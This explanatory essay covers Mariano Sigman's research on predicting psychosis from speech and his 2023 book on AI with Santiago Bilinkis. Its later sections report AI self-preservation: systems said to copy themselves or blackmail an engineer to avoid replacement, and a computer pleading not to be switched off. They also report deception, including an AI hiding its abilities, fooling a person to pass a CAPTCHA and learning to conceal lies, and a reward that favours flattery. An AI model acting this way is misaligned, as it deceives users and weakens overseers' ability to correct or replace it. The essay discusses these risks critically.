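Psychosis is a state in which people lose touch with reality, for example through hallucinations or delusions. One sign is disorganised speech, which psychiatrists usually assess by listening. Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues (2015), in *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths*, tested whether a computer could find warning signs before the illness began. The team, which again included Sigman and Cecchi, analysed interviews of about an hour with 34 people aged 14 to 27 who already had mild symptoms. Clinicians followed them for up to two and a half years, and five developed psychosis 3 to 16 months after the interview.

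The computer used three measurements: the lowest coherence between two neighbouring phrases, the length of the longest phrase, and how often the person used words such as "which" and "that". It treated each person's measurements as a point in space and drew the smallest flat-sided solid that enclosed everyone who had not developed psychosis. All five people who became ill fell outside it, so the published accuracy was 100%. The best prediction from standard clinical ratings was 79% accurate, missing three of the five and wrongly predicting psychosis in four of the others. This was a weak comparison, since predicting that nobody would become ill would have been right for 29 of the 34, or 85%.

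With only five cases, chance could have contributed a lot to the perfect score. Even if the team had fixed the method in advance, finding five out of five would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true detection rate as low as 48%. Instead, the team picked the most useful measurements using the same small group. Bedi and colleagues warned that their figure might be too high and called for a larger study.

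The test, as the paper describes it, also has a problem. The team left out one person at a time, drew the solid around the rest and checked whether the missing person fell inside. But each corner of the solid is one of the participants, so leaving that person out shrinks the solid and they must fall outside it. A solid has at least four corners, so the procedure should have misclassified at least four of the 29 and been no more than 88% accurate. A score of 100% is possible only if those participants were included when the computer drew the solid.

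Corcoran and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of psychosis across protocols and risk cohorts using automated language analysis*, then tried the method on other people, studying 93 people at high risk from two sites. Their model predicted psychosis from lower and more variable coherence and less use of possessive pronouns. It was 83% accurate in the group they used to build it, according to *Predicting Ultra-High Risk Outcomes Using Linguistic and Acoustic Measures* (Tan, Lieu and colleagues, 2025). *Language abnormalities in schizophrenia* reports 79% accuracy in the test group, which was the original 34 people. The result suggests that speech contains some useful information, but several of the same researchers worked on both studies, and the measurements that predicted psychosis had changed.

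In a more independent test, Tan and colleagues analysed 45-second recordings of 41 people in Singapore at high risk of psychosis, 12 of whom became psychotic. Coherence did not differ between the groups, and none of the models predicted psychosis better than chance. Some predicted who would recover from high-risk status, but with wide margins of error. The study was not an exact replication, because the recordings were far shorter than the New York interviews and the team compared neighbouring words instead of phrases, using a different kind of vector.

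The wider evidence is similarly mixed. *Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Carrió and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies with 1,313 participants. Only three directly tested the prediction of psychosis, with accuracies from 79% to 100%, and two of those were the studies by Bedi and Corcoran. Three studies found lower coherence in people at risk than in healthy people, but another found higher coherence. Zhang and colleagues warn that small samples encourage overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of a few people and then fails on others.

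Two further studies raise doubts about coherence itself. *Three dimensions of speech coherence in people with early psychosis*, from 2025, found changes in people who had had a first episode, but largely not in people at high risk. In 2026, *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts* compared coherence with one common measure, the average similarity between consecutive words. With modern word vectors, the two rose together in English but moved in opposite directions in Chinese. Bedi's team had compared phrases and used the minimum similarity, so this does not directly refute their result, but it does show that word similarity is not a direct measure of coherence.

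### The mental health talk and Sigmind

Sigman presented the work on ancient texts and psychosis in his 2016 TED talk, *Your words may predict your future mental health*. He told the audience that an algorithm based on semantic coherence had predicted with 100% accuracy which of the 34 participants would develop psychosis. He hoped that automatic analysis of speech and writing would lead to a very different kind of mental health care. He gave coherence a larger role in the talk than it has in the paper. The algorithm also needed phrase length and word choice, and coherence contributed almost nothing to the correlation between the three measurements and the participants' symptoms.

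*Artificial and Human Intelligence in Mental Health*, which Sigman and colleagues published in *AI Magazine* in 2021, argues that psychiatric diagnosis has changed little in decades while technology has transformed the rest of medicine, and that AI could now change it quickly. Sigman and his colleagues expect friction, because psychiatrists would have to be explicit about their goals. They also suggest that work on mental health could return AI to one of its original purposes, the study of human intelligence.

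Sigmind, the company Sigman founded in 2020, set out to put such tools into practice. This is difficult because most people at high risk never develop psychosis. In the Singapore cohort, only about 10% did so within two years. Suppose a test was right 80% of the time, both for people who became ill and for people who did not. Among 100 people at high risk, it would correctly flag eight of the ten who became ill but wrongly flag 18 of the other 90, so more than two-thirds of its warnings would be false. A doctor might still use it to decide whom to see more often, but not to make a diagnosis. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers have done little so far to test whether language markers are reliable, specific and useful enough for clinics.

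### *El poder de las palabras*

In his 2022 book *El poder de las palabras*, Sigman argues that conversation, including with oneself, can change beliefs and feelings that seem fixed. The book is partly a practical guide, and it mixes research with philosophy and stories from everyday life.

Sigman's argument about conversation has the most support from his own research. The crowd experiment shows that a minute of discussion can correct a mistaken belief, and the moral debates show that people with opposing views often find a position they can all accept. Sigman's team collected the revised answers within minutes, so the experiments cannot show whether a change of mind lasts. Both also used small groups with a clear task and a time limit, so they cannot show whether discussion has the same effect in a family argument or on social media.

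The claims about self-talk and emotion rest mainly on other scientists' work and on anecdote. None of the audience experiments asked people to change how they spoke to themselves. The speech studies didn't test the claims either, because they used language to detect a mental state, not to alter it. Even if incoherent speech proves to be an early sign of psychosis, that would not show that speaking more coherently could prevent the illness.

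## How Sigman came to write about AI, and what Sigman says

*Artificial*, which Sigman wrote with Santiago Bilinkis, came out in 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. Its subtitle, *La nueva inteligencia y el contorno de lo humano*, means "the new intelligence and the outline of the human". The book's claims belong to both writers, so Sigman's own views are easier to pick out in an interview he gave alone that October.

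### Sigman and Bilinkis

Bilinkis is an Argentine entrepreneur who has founded several companies and attended Singularity University, a Californian organisation that runs courses on new technology. On a 2023 podcast, Multiverses' *Santiago Bilinkis — Artificial Intelligence*, he explained how his views had changed over three books, the third of which was *Artificial*. He was very optimistic about technology in the first, from 2014, and less so in the second, which dealt with algorithms that use personal data to make people act against their own interests. Then ChatGPT let ordinary people use AI directly, which he called a "game changer".

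Sigman told Martínez Ron (2023), in an interview for the Spanish news site elDiario.es, that people know very little about AI because they have so little contact with it, and that he wanted the book to help change this. He did not describe the book as a continuation of his research, though a reader might well see it that way. He had already used computers to analyse speech, founded Sigmind and asked audiences whether researchers may delete an AI that objects.

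It is unclear how the collaboration began or who wrote which chapters. The publisher, Penguin Random House, presents the book as a conversation between the two men. Bilinkis said on the podcast that he had introduced a thought experiment in which a person wakes up in prison without knowing why. The prisoner's best course is to pretend to be asleep, count the guards and learn how the doors open. A conscious computer that saw people as a threat might hide its abilities for the same reason. He also mentioned the book's comparison with former colonies, which often keep close ties to the countries that ruled them. He hoped machines might likewise feel attached to the people who made them, though he admitted this could be naive.

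These clues don't clearly show who wrote what. On the same podcast, Bilinkis imagined a computer that begs people not to turn it off because it might not be the same when it comes back on. This is very close to the dilemma that Sigman and Ariely had put to an audience in 2017. Sigman and Bilinkis probably borrowed from each other, so we can't assume that Sigman wrote everything about minds and Bilinkis everything about machines.

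### From Turing to ChatGPT

The book has a prologue, eleven chapters and an epilogue. It opens with Alan Turing, who helped break German codes in the Second World War and later asked whether machines can think. *Artificial. La nueva Inteligencia y el contorno de la humano* (Miranda Baires, 2025), a review in a Salvadoran journal, outlines the history that follows. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units, remained a minor academic interest for decades. They advanced quickly once graphics processors could do many calculations at once and the internet could supply enough data. The program AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, in 2016 (the review says 2015). Its successor AlphaZero mastered Go and chess by playing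 against itself.

AlphaZero is a good illustration of the book's main idea about how such systems work. Sigman and Bilinkis argue that people no longer have to tell a machine how to do a task. They only have to define its value function, the quantity that it should maximise: "Once we tell it the what, the AI finds the how." AlphaZero's developers gave it the rules and a score of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and it worked out the strategies itself. (Researchers usually call this score the reward or objective. They keep "value function" for the total reward that a system can expect from a given position.)

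A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, starts with a different target. It reads part of a text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Its score for each prediction is:

log *P*(actual next word | words so far)

If the model gives the right word a probability of 50%, it scores about −0.69. At 90% it scores about −0.11, which is better because it is closer to zero. Training adjusts the model's connections to raise the average score over a vast number of predictions. A model predicts better if it picks up the rules of grammar, which nobody programs in. Developers then usually train it further to give answers that people find useful.

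The first stage of training also helps to explain "hallucinations", or invented facts, which Sigman and Bilinkis listed among the main faults of chatbots, because a false sentence can be a very likely continuation of a text. They also warned that chatbots have no information about events after their training, a limit that matters less now that many can search the web. They listed translation and programming among chatbots' strengths.

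Sigman and Bilinkis argue that machines can become more intelligent than the humans who design and train them, just as a pupil can surpass a teacher. They call the common assumption that this is impossible a fallacy. Neural networks can detect features that people cannot, and learn things that nobody taught them. The argument is strongest for games. AlphaZero's score came from the rules and not from a human player's opinion, so its training did not limit it to a human level. It is less obvious how a model that learns by predicting human writing could surpass the people who wrote it, although it can draw on far more knowledge than any one person has. Developers now also train language models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, which makes the models' training more like AlphaZero's.

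The authors also give practical advice on writing good prompts, the instructions a person gives a chatbot, which they expected would soon be a basic skill. They argue that knowing what to ask and how to ask it is not enough, because the answer also improves when the person provides more information.

### Education, work and war

Sigman and Bilinkis call their chapter on education "Educational earthquake". Their main worry is "cognitive sedentarism", the mental counterpart of a life without exercise. They fear that people who leave too much thinking to machines may lose abilities they need to think independently, such as concentration, reading, good use of language, and logical and mathematical thought. They do not want schools to reject AI, which can write material from a particular character's point of view, connect a lesson with a pupil's interests and make it worthwhile again to ask good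 questions.

The research on training children's executive functions gives some reason to doubt this argument, because gains often did not spread beyond what the children practised. If losses are equally specific, a person who stops doing arithmetic will get worse at arithmetic without becoming a worse thinker in general. But that research measured only gains, and reading may be a special case because so much other learning depends on it.

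The authors mostly ask questions about work: which jobs will disappear, whether enough new ones will replace them and what will happen to wages. The outcome could be the ancient Greek dream of freedom from basic chores, or mass unemployment and greater inequality. They expect AI to differ from earlier technologies because it will make people ask what they are here to do.

They see a similar mix of promise and danger in psychology. AI could help detect mental health problems early, a use Sigman had explored in his own research, but it also encourages people to hand over sensitive information. They connect the algorithms that platforms use to hold people's attention with rising anxiety, eating disorders and depression, especially among the young. They treat that rise as a reason for caution about AI, but don't show that AI caused it.

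The book's darkest pages are about war and artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people across almost all intellectual tasks. In the nearer future, the authors fear wars between people with machines on each side, but with AGI, the conflict could be between people and machines. They argue that nobody can guarantee an AGI would respect human rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional "laws of robotics", the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. Humans rule other animals because humans are more intelligent, they write, so people are right to fear anything that could decide whether they go free, on a lead or in a cage.

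In the last chapter, "Between utopia and dystopia", Sigman and Bilinkis put this more strongly, arguing that the most intelligent species sets the rules. Machines may follow human directions in their "childhood", but at some point they will probably become the most intelligent species and set the rules. The book says earlier that people choose the value function, but Sigman and Bilinkis do not expect that to last.

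Penguin Random House nevertheless calls the authors "anything but pessimistic", and the introduction to Martínez Ron's interview places the book far from both apocalyptic messages and uncritical optimism. Miranda Baires recommends it as an excellent, readable and rigorous introduction, but mostly summarises the authors' arguments without testing them. Miranda Baires also stresses that whoever defines a value function builds in their own biases and interests, a useful addition to the idea that people need only supply "the what".

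### Sigman's own position in 2023

Sigman sounded calmer in the interview than in the book's last chapter. When Martínez Ron asked about the book's claim that humanity's days as the most intelligent species seem to be numbered, Sigman replied that machines will overtake people, but not necessarily soon.

He thought AI differed from earlier technologies, such as pencils and bombs, because it has some autonomy and makes decisions within the limits of its programming. He called this a "sense of agency". He added that many of these decisions involve an AI observing itself, which makes it more like the human intellect. If it could also make copies of itself with small changes that made them fitter, he thought, it would begin to resemble a species. The remark about self-observation is close to his work on metacognition, although he did not mention that research.

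Sigman rejected the idea of AI as a new god. He said that it makes decisions, but people must judge whether those decisions are worth anything. He also did not want people to treat it as an enemy. He saw the computer Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion Garry Kasparov as a contest between two human abilities, building computers and reasoning with the unaided brain, though many saw it as a defeat for humanity. He compared AI to a jungle, which is dangerous but full of life.

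He advised people to talk to a chatbot as Socrates talked to other people, because thinking is easier with someone to answer back. He agreed with Martínez Ron that the chatbot was a kind of sparring partner. It may help a person find the right question or suggest an idea worth keeping, but it is "not a provider of truths". This advice suits language models because a wrong answer can still be useful to argue with. It works less well for people who know too little about a subject to notice the mistakes.

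The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned that AI could endanger democracy because it has "hacked" language, the operating system of human culture. Sigman agreed that this might happen, but said that history is full of such manipulation and that people can destroy their principles and values without AI. This is true, but it doesn't answer Harari's concern that AI makes manipulation easier. Sigman himself accepted that AI gives people who use it against others a great capacity to manipulate.

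### Can a tool make its own decisions?

Sigman described AI as a tool or a muse, but also as something that makes its own decisions. These descriptions are compatible if they apply to different decisions. For example, the owner of a chess program decides whether to play, and the program chooses the moves. Similarly, a person can set an AI's goal and let it work out the method, which is how the value function works in the book.

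Sigman's advice depends on someone judging each decision before it takes effect. This matched most people's experience in 2023, when they typed a question into ChatGPT and read the answer. It fits AI agents less well, because they carry out a long series of steps, such as writing and running a program, and may do a great deal before anyone looks at the result. Hadad (2026) reports in *Si creamos una especie o criatura más inteligente que nosotros* that by November 2026 Bilinkis was explaining how agents are changing work. A person can ignore bad advice from a sparring partner but may not be able to undo what an agent has already done, so Sigman's point about agency holds up better than his description of AI as a tool.

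### What a value function leaves open

Even if people choose the goal, the system may not behave as they intended. One reason is that the score used to train it may not measure what they want. Suppose developers train a chatbot to maximise users' ratings, and users give points for accuracy but also, without noticing, for flattery. An honest answer gets 8 points for accuracy and none for flattery. A worse answer gets 5 for accuracy and 4 for flattery, for a total of 9, so training will favour it.

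A perfect score would still leave a second problem. Training can only reward what a system does in the situations it meets. If π is the system's strategy, its average score in training is:

*S*(π) = Σ *p*(*x*) *V*(*x*, π(*x*))

Here *p*(*x*) is how often situation *x* comes up in training, and *V* is the value of what the system does in that situation. If a situation never comes up, *p*(*x*) is zero and behaviour there has no effect on the score. For example, the strategies "follow instructions" and "follow instructions unless someone is about to replace you" get the same score if replacement never comes up in training, so the value function cannot determine which one the system learns.

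Experiments suggest that this gap matters in practice. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to develop modern neural networks, told a World Economic Forum podcast that AI systems have goals "that we did not put in" and that go against their instructions. In experiments, he said, systems that learn that a new version will replace them may hack other computers to copy themselves, or blackmail the engineer responsible. In May 2026, according to Sur's *La inteligencia que inquieta*, Bengio insisted that there was already empirical evidence of AI systems acting against instructions. The experiments count against the idea that people can specify the goal and leave the rest to the machine. However, they show only what systems can do under test, not how often they do it in ordinary use or why. The cause could be gaps in training, a badly chosen score or habits learned from human writing.

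Research on the inside of AI models also suggests that the value function doesn't settle how a system will behave, since there would be much less need for such work if it did. In *Hay mucho pesimismo en la misma comunidad que hace las IA*, De Ambrosio (2026) interviewed Nicolás Martorell, a neuroscientist and software engineer at the University of Buenos Aires who studies what happens inside these "artificial brains" to produce their behaviour.

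Sigman had partly considered this problem. Martínez Ron raised a case in which an AI got past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, by convincing a person that it was blind. Sigman compared AI to children, who become good at deceiving and have to break some rules before they learn the consequences. He said learning means understanding exceptions as well as following rules to the letter. He was not very worried that AI would take its instructions too literally, because neural networks balance many rules at once, as the brain does when a hungry person wants to eat but knows not to steal someone else's food.

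That is a reasonable answer to the old fear of a machine that follows a careless order literally, but it does not address Bengio's examples, in which systems went against their instructions. The comparison with children also assumes that AI will grow out of deception. Children learn the consequences of lying partly because they live with people who catch them and whose trust they want to keep. Training can penalize only the lies that someone detects, so a system may learn either to be honest or to hide its lies better.

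### What has changed since 2023

Bilinkis has become more insistent about the dangers, though his emphasis has changed more than his argument. In 2023 he was more worried about people using AI against one another than about machines turning on people, and thought that AGI might be five or fifty years away. He still hoped that good early relations with conscious machines would build trust. In October 2026 he told Bartaburu (2026), in *La tecnología avanza a una velocidad que las instituciones humanas*, that technology was moving too fast for human institutions to keep up. Later that month, Aponte (2026), in *No quisiera estar en el lugar de nuestros hijos*, reported his view that AI could become one of the greatest risks to humanity. Hadad reported that in November he urged limits and regulation, and called it ridiculous to think that people would set the rules for a more intelligent species.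 The point about setting the rules was already in the last chapter of *Artificial*.

Attributing these later warnings to Sigman would be a mistake. He discussed the book in Medellín in 2025, and Hay Festival's *Mariano Sigman in conversation with Claudia Aponte* (2025) billed the event as covering both the benefits and the challenges of AI. The agency Thinking Heads still offers a talk by him on how AI changes ideas of what it means to be human. The event and the talk suggest that he is still interested in AI, but neither shows that his view has changed. His next book was *Amistad*, which elPeriódico (2025) covered that April as a new essay on friendship, written with the novelist Jacobo Bergareche.

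In 2023 Sigman said that AI could not yet write a book like *Artificial*, and that he didn't know whether it would take two, five or ten years. He saw nothing to stop a person from one day giving an AI all the information and getting back a book with their own ideas and style. Three years later, language models can turn an author's notes and earlier writing into a book-length manuscript in a similar style. Whether the result is as good as a book by two experienced authors depends on the material and the editing, but ten years now looks much too long.

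Neither author used ChatGPT to write *Artificial*. Bilinkis said on Multiverses that he wanted to recognise himself in the text, even if ChatGPT could write better than he does ("perhaps it could"). Sigman was less sure that authorship is clear. He told Martínez Ron that all human creativity builds on earlier work, and asked who had built Chartres Cathedral, since laying the last stone did not make someone its author.
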